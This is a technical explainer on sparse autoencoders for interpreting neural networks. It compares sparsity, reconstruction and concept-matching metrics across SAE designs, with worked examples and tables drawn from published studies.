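# How sparse autoencoder metrics relate: reconstruction, sparsity and semantic preservation

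## What a sparse autoencoder does and what each metric measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model or an image model. When the larger network processes a word or a picture, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. The SAE selects a few entries from a large dictionary it has learned and combines them to rebuild that vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute, hope that each entry will stand for one concept a person can recognise.

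Checking that hope is hard, because nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) say in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, that this is why the field relies on stand-in measures. The two oldest are the sparsity of the code and the accuracy of the reconstruction. Researchers have since added many others, and the scores often conflict.

### Why single neurons respond to several concepts

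Many neurons, the individual coordinates of the activation vector, are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from knowing that it fired.

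The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that corresponds to a direction in activation space. An n-dimensional space can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions, but its features then interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like slight activity in others whose directions are not exactly perpendicular to it.

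In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in small networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions with little interference because they seldom occur together.

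Recovering such features requires a nonlinear step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. One feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. Setting negative values to zero recovers the first feature, and setting positive values to zero and flipping the sign recovers the second, unless both features occur at once. As the features become rarer, this recovery becomes nearly perfect, while the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance.

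Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that this happens when features are at right angles to each other but their directions do not line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires on one feature only, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that dictionary methods can also find interpretable features without superposition. Finding such features with an SAE is therefore weak evidence about how the network stores them.

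### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is a latent, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes a code z with one entry per latent, and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ measures how strongly one latent's pattern is present in the input. The activation function σ sets most of these measurements to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a latent's decoder direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's activation. The bias $b_{dec}$ holds whatever is common to all inputs. (Some versions skip the subtraction of $b_{dec}$ at the start.)

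The width is usually larger than the dimension of x, often much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 512 neurons with expansion factors (width divided by input dimension) from 1 to 256. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

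The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by the coefficient λ, is a penalty S on codes that are not sparse. Neither term refers to concepts, so the case for SAEs rests on the assumption that a sparse and accurate code will also correspond to the features in the network.

### How the main designs enforce sparsity

The original design uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more natural, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The L1 penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Ignore all latents but one, and suppose it has a decoder direction of length one and should have activation a. If its actual activation is z and the penalty has weight λ, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is lowest at z = a − λ/2,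 so every active latent ends up too weak by λ/2. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) also describes how smaller encoder weights with larger decoder directions lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the set of active latents. Developers prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder directions or by weighting the penalty by that length.

TopK SAEs keep the k largest encoder values for each input and set the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error, not a sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues chose this design partly because it let them set the sparsity directly. In some of their runs without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died, meaning they stopped firing altogether during training. They reduced this to 7 percent in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder and decoder with matching weights and adding an auxiliary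 loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

A fixed k gives every input the same number of active latents, however much information the input contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead. For n inputs, the encoder keeps the n × k largest values wherever they occur in the batch. Some inputs then had a single active latent and others more than 80. After training, one global threshold replaces the batch rule, so the code for an input no longer depends on the other inputs in the batch.

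JumpReLU SAEs (Rajamanoharan et al.) give each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. This helps with latents whose value is slightly positive even when the concept is absent. An ordinary ReLU can remove these false positives only by lowering the bias, which also weakens the true activations. The JumpReLU loss directly penalises the number of active latents. That number has no usable gradient, so training estimates one from the inputs that fall close to the threshold. Users normally have to try several values of the penalty weight λ to reach the sparsity they want.

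The name Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls, covers two different designs. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the dictionary. They choose increasing sizes m₁ < m₂ < … and add up one reconstruction error for each size:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m_i} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents alone. The full loss also includes an auxiliary term to reduce dead latents. The early latents must reconstruct the input without the later ones, which pushes them towards general concepts and leaves specific ones to later latents. The experiments on the language model Gemma 2 2B use BatchTopK to enforce sparsity.

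*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) nests the number of active latents instead. Its SAE works on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. The SAE reconstructs each input several times, with k, the number of active latents, doubling from 64 up to the full width. The loss is a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors. The latents have no fixed order. At inference the SAE can use the ReLU without TopK, so far more latents may be active than in the other designs. Results for one kind of Matryoshka SAE may not hold for the other.

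### Sparsity, reconstruction error and loss recovered

L0 is the average number of active latents per input:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z \rVert_0$$

A TopK SAE has an L0 of k by design, except when the top k values occasionally include a negative one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) compares SAEs at k = 64, so it treats L0 as constant.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the first term of the loss, $\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. Some implementations also divide by the number of coordinates. In either form, the number depends on the scale of the activations and means little across models. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the scale:

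$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

The denominator of FVU is the error from predicting the mean activation x̄ for every input. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. Gao and colleagues report the same quantity as normalised MSE, and many papers report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU.

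Cosine similarity measures the angle between input and reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert}\right]$$

Cosine similarity ignores vector length. If an SAE returned every vector at half its original length, cosine similarity would be 1, while FVU would be 0.25 for data with mean zero. Zaigrajew and colleagues defend the measure for CLIP, where users commonly rescale all vectors to the same length anyway.

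Loss recovered moves the test into the network. The researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction, lets the language model run on, and records the cross-entropy H*, the usual measure of error in next-word prediction. Two reference runs set the scale:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

$H_{orig}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, and $H_0$ is the loss after the researcher sets the activation to zero. Using $H_0$ as the baseline inflates the SAE's score, because zeroing an activation can severely damage the model. If the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the SAE is 3.2 and the loss with zeros is 12, loss recovered is 0.98. With a milder baseline whose loss is 6, the same SAE would score 0.93.

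Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, yet GPT-4 with that SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid the baseline by reporting the increase in loss itself, $H^* - H_{orig}$.

### A worked example

An example SAE has three input dimensions and four latents, with decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0). The first and fourth latents point in opposite directions along the same dimension. The encoder uses the same four directions and applies TopK with k = 2. All biases are zero.

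For the input (3, 4, 1), the encoder computes 3, 4, 1 and −3. TopK keeps the two largest values, which gives the code (3, 4, 0, 0) and the reconstruction (3, 4, 0). The squared error is 1. FVU is defined only when the inputs vary, so we need a second input. For (−3, 2, 1), the encoder computes −3, 2, 1 and 3. The code is (0, 2, 0, 3), the reconstruction is (−3, 2, 0), and the squared error is 1.

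The mean of the two inputs is (0, 3, 1), and each input is at a squared distance of 10 from it. FVU is therefore (1 + 1) / (10 + 10) = 0.1, at an L0 of 2. Other values of k give the following scores.

| L0 | Share of zeros in the code | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

These rows show the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy for one dictionary. A training method's sparsity-reconstruction frontier is the best reconstruction it reaches at each level of sparsity. Most papers on new SAE designs compare these frontiers.

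At k = 2 the error is (0, 0, 1) for both inputs, a constant offset that a decoder bias of (0, 0, 1) would remove. Whether this offset lowers explained variance depends on the formula. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses the full squared error, which gives an explained variance of 0.9 here. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in each coordinate, which gives 1 because a constant error has zero variance.

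The middle column of the table can confuse readers of the literature. Zaigrajew and colleagues define "L0" as the share of zeros, so a higher value means sparser, whereas a lower count of active latents means sparser. The share also rises with width when the number of active latents stays the same. With 64 active latents, it is 99.0 percent at a width of 6,144 and 99.7 percent at 24,576.

Converting the share of inactive latents to a count of active ones can change how sparse an SAE looks. One of their Matryoshka SAEs has a share of 0.829 at width 6,144, which means roughly 1,050 active latents for a 768-dimensional input. Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the usual range for language models. The conversion is approximate, since the same table lists 0.950 for a TopK SAE with k = 64, although the definition implies at least 0.99. From here on, L0 means the number of active latents.

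### Sorting the metrics by what they compare

Karvonen and colleagues group their tests by the ability each is meant to measure, such as concept detection or disentanglement. Grouping metrics by the objects they compare is more useful for predicting when two scores will agree. The last column of the table lists a change to the SAE that would not affect the scores in that row.

| What the metric compares | Metrics | Change that does not affect the scores |
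|---|---|---|
| The code alone | L0 | Any change in what the active latents stand for |
| Input with reconstruction | MSE, FVU, cosine similarity, loss recovered, probes on reconstructions | A different code that decodes to the same vector |
| Input with the whole code | CKNNA, full-code probes | A rotation of the code, which mixes all latents together |
| Single latents with concepts | Concept neurons, k-sparse probing, automated interpretation | Damage to anything outside the latents and concepts under test |

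Several of these metrics need a longer description than this table allows, and later sections give their procedures. In brief:

- Probes on reconstructions check whether a linear classifier gives the same answers on x̂ as on x.
- CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment) scores how far the inputs that are close together in the original space are also close together in the code.
- Full-code probes train a linear classifier on all latents at once.
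- Concept neurons are latents that a stated rule matches to a named concept, for instance because the decoder direction lies close to CLIP's vector for a word.
- k-sparse probing trains a classifier on only the k latents most related to a concept.
- Automated interpretation asks a language model to describe a latent and then to predict from the description when it fires.

The metrics in the second row should mostly improve and worsen together. If x̂ equals x, then FVU is 0, cosine similarity and loss recovered are 1, and every probe gives its original answer. When reconstruction is nearly perfect, the metrics therefore agree almost automatically, and their agreement adds little independent evidence. When reconstruction is worse, they can disagree, because FVU counts error in every direction equally, while a probe or the language model depends on some directions much more than others.

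L0 and FVU trade off against each other, and either one is easy to perfect alone. An SAE that never fires has an L0 of zero. Principal component analysis, which Karvonen and colleagues include as a baseline, reconstructs perfectly with about as many active components as the input has dimensions. An SAE could even have a perfect sparsity-reconstruction frontier and no structure worth interpreting. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything by placing a latent at every point of the space.

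Rotating a good code would blend all its latents together and destroy its sparsity, but scores for the whole code would stay the same. CKNNA depends only on inner products between codes and on which codes are neighbours, and a rotation preserves both. A full-code probe can undo the rotation by adjusting its weights, at least if its training does not penalise them. These scores measure whether information about meaning is present somewhere in the code, which is a weaker property than having one latent per concept.

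Only the metrics in the last row test that property directly, and they don't all measure the same part of a latent. Matching by decoder direction measures what the latent adds to the reconstruction, while k-sparse probing and automated interpretation measure when it fires, which the encoder determines. A latent can have a decoder direction close to the vector for "dog" and still fail to fire on half the pictures of dogs. It would then pass the decoder-direction test but might fail the other two.

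## The case for reconstruction at a given sparsity

Researchers usually compare SAE designs at the same L0 and prefer the one that reconstructs activations most accurately. The main reason is that they can use an SAE to interpret only the part of an activation that its latents reconstruct. However clear those latents are, they leave the rest of the activation unexplained.

Reconstruction errors matter in circuit analysis, in which researchers trace how latents in one layer affect later layers and the output. To match the network exactly, researchers have to add an "error node" wherever an SAE misses part of an activation. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report on an AI Safety Camp project, notes that nobody can label these nodes, yet they often account for a substantial share of the causal influence, especially on complex or rare prompts. The project also re-ran an experiment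 on how the language model Gemma 2 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads and adds to, did much more damage than removing those in the attention and MLP outputs.

Reconstruction error also needs no labels. The target is the activation itself, so a researcher can score an SAE on any text, including text about concepts that nobody thought to list. Computing the error takes little enough compute to use it in training. By contrast, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) note in *Interpretability as Compression* that interpretability ratings have no gradient to train on and are often slow to collect.

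The score is also fairly stable across random seeds. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of eight SAEs three times with different seeds, and the standard deviation of the error stayed below 3 percent of its mean. The three runs shared their starting weights, so runs from scratch could vary more. However, according to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the dictionary's decoder directions still differ between seeds.

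Sparsity stops an SAE from copying its input. *Position* (2025) explains that a classic autoencoder cannot copy its input because its hidden layer is narrower. An SAE with ReLU could do so by giving every dimension two latents, one for positive values and one for negative. For the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small, that SAE would have an L0 of about 768, so requiring an L0 of 50 or 100 rules it out.

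### Drawing and reading a frontier

Researchers draw a sparsity-reconstruction frontier by training several SAEs of one design on the same layer, with the same width and data, and varying only the sparsity. They plot each SAE as a point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and reconstruction error on the vertical axis. The line through the points is the design's frontier, and a lower line is better. One SAE dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one.

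Yin and colleagues evaluated SAEs from the SAEBench release on layer 8 of Pythia-160m, a small language model. All the SAEs in this table have 4,096 latents.

| Design | L0 | MSE × 100 | Rise in model loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 0.404 | 94.5% |
| Rational | 121 | 1.69 | 0.187 | 97.5% |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 0.116 | 98.4% |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 0.125 | 98.3% |
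| TopK | 640 | 0.15 | 0.010 | 99.9% |

Yin and colleagues designed the rational SAE, whose activation function is a ratio of two polynomials with a shape learned in training. They made it by fine-tuning the ReLU SAE in the first row. The result dominates the original, with 35 percent less error and one fewer active latent. Extra training explains little of this, since a control with the activation function held fixed only reached an error of 2.54. The two frontiers can also be compared at equal error, where the rational SAE used about half as many active latents as the ReLU SAE.

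The JumpReLU SAE and the sparser TopK SAE are harder to rank, because TopK has slightly less error but uses five more latents. A fair comparison needs the rest of both curves. The dense end of a frontier is not very informative, as the last row shows. With 640 active latents for a 768-dimensional input, the code is barely sparse, and the JumpReLU SAEs at that L0 also recovered 99.9 percent of the loss.

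Frontiers from different layers are not comparable. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for diffusion language models, reports that explained variance rises steadily with L0, but that deeper layers typically need a larger L0 to reach the same level. The metric on the vertical axis also matters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs from its Qwen3 suite at an L0 of 80 and 160. Doubling L0 had little effect on explained variance but generally improved the model's loss, so a reader who saw only explained variance might conclude that the sparser SAEs were nearly as good.

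### Why sparsity costs accuracy and how width helps

With a fixed dictionary, allowing one more active latent cannot make the best reconstruction worse, because its activation could be zero. Usually the extra latent accounts for some of the remaining error, so error falls as L0 rises.

A wider dictionary can include every latent in a narrower one, so its best reconstruction at any L0 is at least as good. The gain comes from single latents that replace several. Suppose an SAE has one latent for concept A and one for concept B. A wider SAE can add a third, for A and B together, whose decoder direction is the sum of the other two. The original latents then fire only when their concept occurs alone. If A and B occur with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and together with probability $p_{AB}$, the average number of active latents falls from $p_A + p_B$ to $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$. The reconstruction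 does not change, so the SAE can activate other latents to reduce error elsewhere at the same L0. Choosing SAEs by their reconstruction at a given L0 can therefore favor latents that mix two concepts.

The benefit of width is sometimes small in trained SAEs. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, and found that width barely changed the model's loss at a given L0. In He and colleagues' suite, SAEs on attention outputs preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers with 65,000 latents than with 16,000.

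Error also seems to have a lower limit. Gao and colleagues found that it falls with width along a power law towards a constant above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the source of the error by fitting a linear map from activations to their error vectors. The map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the predictable part shrank as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. Widening SAEs of the same kind may therefore never remove the unpredictable part.

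### Minimum description length

L0 treats width as free, although picking out one latent among 16 million takes more information than picking out one among 4,000. Ayonrinde and colleagues count this information in bits. They imagine sending an activation to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender transmits its activation, with a precision of B bits, and its position in a dictionary of D latents, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits. The description length is then at most about

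$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Suppose an SAE on GPT-2 has 65 of 25,000 latents active per token. Each active latent takes 7 bits for its value and about 14.6 bits to identify which latent it is, so the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The minimum description length principle is to choose the SAE with the shortest description among those whose error is within a set limit.

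A short code can still be unreadable, as any compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition, independent additivity, which requires that a person can understand each latent separately and add up the explanations. They argue that a linear decoder satisfies this condition because each latent adds its own vector regardless of the other latents.

They tried the principle on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with almost the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, but the images are simple and the latents were judged by looking at a sample of them.

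Description length can also be used to decide when a joint latent for A and B is worth having. If latents are either on or off, one that fires with probability p takes $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits to encode. Suppose A and B each occur in 10 percent of inputs. If they coincide in 5 percent, two latents take 0.94 bits per input and three take 0.86, so adding the joint latent shortens the description. If they are independent and coincide in only 1 percent, three latents take 0.95 bits, so two are better. The joint latent gives a lower L0 in both cases.

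The method can rank only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction. If one SAE needs 1,200 bits at an FVU of 0.10 and another needs 1,400 bits at 0.07, the formula does not determine which is better. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own GPT-2 comparison, where the SAE explained 93 percent of the variance but they treat the original numbers as lossless. A researcher still has to choose an acceptable error and then train enough SAEs to find several that meet it. In effect, description length compares the sparsity of SAEs at a fixed reconstruction error and adds a penalty for width.

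### An SAE with one active latent

This matters for the extreme case that Gao and colleagues raised, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input. It would be the best possible point on any reconstruction-sparsity frontier, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing.

For GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate the description length of a lookup table with one latent for each possible sequence of 128 tokens. They report 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives about 2,006: 128 × log₂ 50,257 bits to identify the active latent and 7 for its activation. The ordinary SAE still needs fewer bits, at 1,405, though its advantage is much smaller than the paper suggests. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder. That is reasonable for an ordinary SAE, whose decoder is sent only once, but a lookup table needs a new entry for every new input. Counting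 the decoder would make the lookup table's description far longer.

Researchers keep the extreme case from distorting comparisons between designs by using SAEs of equal width, but this does not help them choose the width. The MNIST latents that resembled whole digits show that an SAE can move towards memorising examples even when its L0 is well above 1.

### Equal errors with unequal effects

Another objection is that squared error ignores the direction of an error, which affects the model's loss. For a small reconstruction error δ, the loss changes by approximately $g^\top\delta$, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation.

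In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested how much the direction of the reconstruction error matters, using SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Gurnee replaced each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original, then used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. Replacing only a single token's activation gave a similar gap, so errors building up across the text could not explain it. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

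Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the baseline. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random error mostly points in directions where they hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Most of the gap disappeared against these baselines, although how closely they matched SAE errors varied considerably by layer. SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful compared with other errors that resemble real variation. The objection to squared error still holds, because errors of equal length had very different effects depending on their direction.

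The same paper includes end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. They have a large activation error but change the model's predictions only slightly. The table of Pythia SAEs shows a milder mismatch between activation error and effect on the model. TopK has less squared error than JumpReLU and more active latents, but it raises the model's loss more.

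Engels and colleagues' results are more favourable to squared error. They added either the linearly predictable or the unpredictable part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the loss this recovered. The amount recovered was roughly proportional to the size of the part. Within one SAE, the size of a large component of the error can therefore be a fair guide to its effect, even though individual directions differ in their effects.

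Explained variance can also be misleadingly high when one direction dominates the activations. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports SAEs with eight active latents that explained 96 percent of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-410M and 81 percent in Pythia-70M. But relative to the length of the activation, the error was larger in Pythia-410M. Its activations had about 18 times as much variance, nearly all of it along one direction, so reconstructing that direction was enough for a high score. The post's broader claim, that SAEs preserve behaviour less well in larger models, is unreliable because it relies on one briefly trained SAE per setting. With ten times as much training, the order of the two models reversed at 32 active latents.

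### Measuring the effect directly

Defenders of the criterion can keep the frontier and put loss recovered, or the rise in loss, on the vertical axis. This still needs no concept labels, and it weights each error by its effect on the model. It takes more compute, because the language model must process the text again with the reconstruction in place. Yin and colleagues used about 4.1 million tokens to measure squared error and a tenth as many to measure loss.

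*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rise in loss of 0.080 to 0.238 nats per prediction across nine language models. The paper also tests a variant that keeps the direction of greatest variance out of the SAE and restores it afterwards. This cut the rise by 44 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 1 percent in Pythia-70M. In some models, a single dominant direction seems to account for much of the rise.

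Loss has a blind spot, because it depends only on the probability of the correct next token. A reconstruction could leave that probability unchanged while reshuffling all the alternatives, and loss recovered would still be perfect. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) therefore adds a score based on KL divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities:

$$\text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{D_{KL}(P_{orig}\,\|\,P_{SAE})}{D_{KL}(P_{orig}\,\|\,P_{zero})}$$

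Here $P_{orig}$, $P_{SAE}$ and $P_{zero}$ are the model's predictions with the original activation, the reconstruction and zeros.

The two scores can conflict. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that, with 64 active latents, its SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.24, against 0.13 for TopK, and a KL divergence more than four times TopK's. Yet the language model's loss was lower with the SAE's reconstructions than with the original activations. The paper attributes this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that do not help prediction. Even if a reconstruction improves predictions, it still departs from the original model, which matters to a researcher who wants to understand that model.

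All these scores measure the reconstruction as a whole, but many uses of SAEs involve changing only a few latents. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the separate effects of latents predict their joint effect, using six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B. Across three behaviours, the rank correlation between FVU and two measures of error in the joint effects ranged from −0.11 to 0.03, so a low FVU gave almost no indication of whether the latents would act together as expected.

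## The case for sparsity and for counting concept neurons

A low reconstruction error means that the latents together account for most of an activation, but a person may still be unable to understand any of them. Explaining an activation requires interpreting every latent that fires on it, which is manageable with 50 active latents but not with 2,000.

Sparsity should also make each latent more specific. The average latent fires on a share of inputs equal to L0 divided by the width. In an autoencoder with 6,144 latents, that share is about 1 percent when 64 are active and 35 percent when 2,150 are active, and few concepts occur in a third of all pictures. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that sparsity and width had the most influence on whether latents responded to a single concept. They based their benchmark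 on a large user study, so the result reflects human judgement.

An SAE that never fires has a perfect L0, so supporters of sparsity also need to check that the active latents mean something, for example by counting concept neurons.

### Naming a latent from its decoder direction

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, introduced a cheap way to name latents in SAEs for CLIP. They trained an SAE on CLIP's image vectors and used CLIP's text encoder to turn 20,000 common English words into vectors. Each latent then gets the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with its decoder direction:

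$$\text{name}(j) = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos(d_j, t_v)$$

Here $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent j and $t_v$ is the text vector of word v. CLIP's training pulls images towards their captions, so the decoder direction for "striped" should lie near the word's text vector.

Rao and colleagues tested the names in a user study. They sampled latents with high, intermediate and low cosine similarity to their assigned word and collected the images that activated each one most. Participants rated whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name fitted it. The latents scored better than CLIP's own neurons, which an existing method had named. The images were less consistent for latents with lower cosine similarity. A low cosine therefore often indicates a latent with no clear concept, which supports using a minimum cosine when counting concept neurons.

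The names also helped change a classifier's behaviour. Rao and colleagues trained it on the latents to tell land birds from waterbirds, using photos in which land birds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water. The test photos included birds on the opposite background. Keeping only the latents with bird-related names raised accuracy from 71.3 to 86.6 percent for land birds on water, and from 57.5 to 71.3 percent for waterbirds on land. Removing those latents instead cut both figures below 29 percent.

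The named latents did less well in a test against human labels. On a dataset of scenes with labelled attributes, they reached a Jaccard index (the overlap between predicted and true labels) of 18.3, while using CLIP to match the images directly to the attribute names gave 22.0. The names can still help a researcher pick out relevant latents, but the latents may detect those attributes less accurately than CLIP itself.

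### Counting concept neurons in CLIP

Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same kind of matching to compare SAE designs. Their SAEs with an expansion factor of 8 have 6,144 latents for CLIP's 768-dimensional image vectors. The strictest count applies three filters:

- The cosine similarity with the best-matching word must exceed 0.42.
- It must be at least twice the similarity with the second-best word.
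- Each latent can have only one concept.

The threshold of 0.42 is demanding, because a random direction in 768 dimensions has an average cosine of 0 with any given word, with a standard deviation of about 0.036. The second filter removes ambiguous matches. A latent with a cosine of 0.50 with "dog" and 0.30 with "fence" fails, because 0.50 is less than twice 0.30. It would pass if its cosine with "fence" were 0.22.

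The next table combines the strictest counts with the other scores for five of the SAEs. Probe agreement is how often a linear classifier makes the same prediction from the reconstruction as from the original. "RW" and "UW" are versions of the Matryoshka SAE. In training, RW gives more weight to reconstructions with few active latents, while UW weights all reconstructions equally.

| SAE | Concept neurons | Share of zeros | Active latents | FVU | Probe agreement | CKNNA |
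|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | 238 | 0.950 | 307 | 0.172 | 0.930 | 0.762 |
| Matryoshka RW | 140 | 0.829 | 1,051 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.809 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 134 | 0.900 | 614 | 0.011 | 0.987 | 0.874 |
| Matryoshka UW | 125 | 0.748 | 1,548 | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.848 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 29 | 0.649 | 2,157 | 0.004 | 0.994 | 0.781 |

A sixth SAE, a ReLU design with the weaker penalty λ = 0.001, has the fewest concept neurons, only 8, despite an FVU of 0.004. The SAE with the worst reconstruction in the table has the most, but even these make up only 3.9 percent of its latents. The other 96 percent may include concepts that the filters miss.

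Both TopK SAEs have more than k active latents, as calculated from their shares of zeros, because Zaigrajew and colleagues remove the TopK limit after training. Every latent with a positive value then fires.

Removing the limit on active latents does not affect the count, which depends only on decoder directions, but it can change FVU, which depends on the latents that are active. The k = 64 SAE learned to reconstruct from its 64 largest values, so the 240 or so extra latents probably add error that training never corrected. Matryoshka SAEs train with many values of k, up to the full width, so removing the limit should harm them less. The FVU of 0.172 may therefore make the k = 64 SAE look worse than it would with the limit used in training.

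None of these codes is sparse by the standards of language-model SAEs, and both Matryoshka SAEs and the ReLU SAE have more active latents than the input has dimensions.

The paper's text gives the number of neurons as 37,445, which is about six times the width of these SAEs (6,144) and more than the width of the largest SAE in the study (24,576). The vocabulary is also too small to explain the figure, since the model card for the released SAEs, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (MSAE) for CLIP*, lists 20,000 concept names. The figure may be an error or a total over several SAEs. The percentages here are out of 6,144 neurons.

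### How the count relates to the other scores

Spearman's rank correlation shows how far two scores put the SAEs in the same order. It is +1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For n SAEs without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

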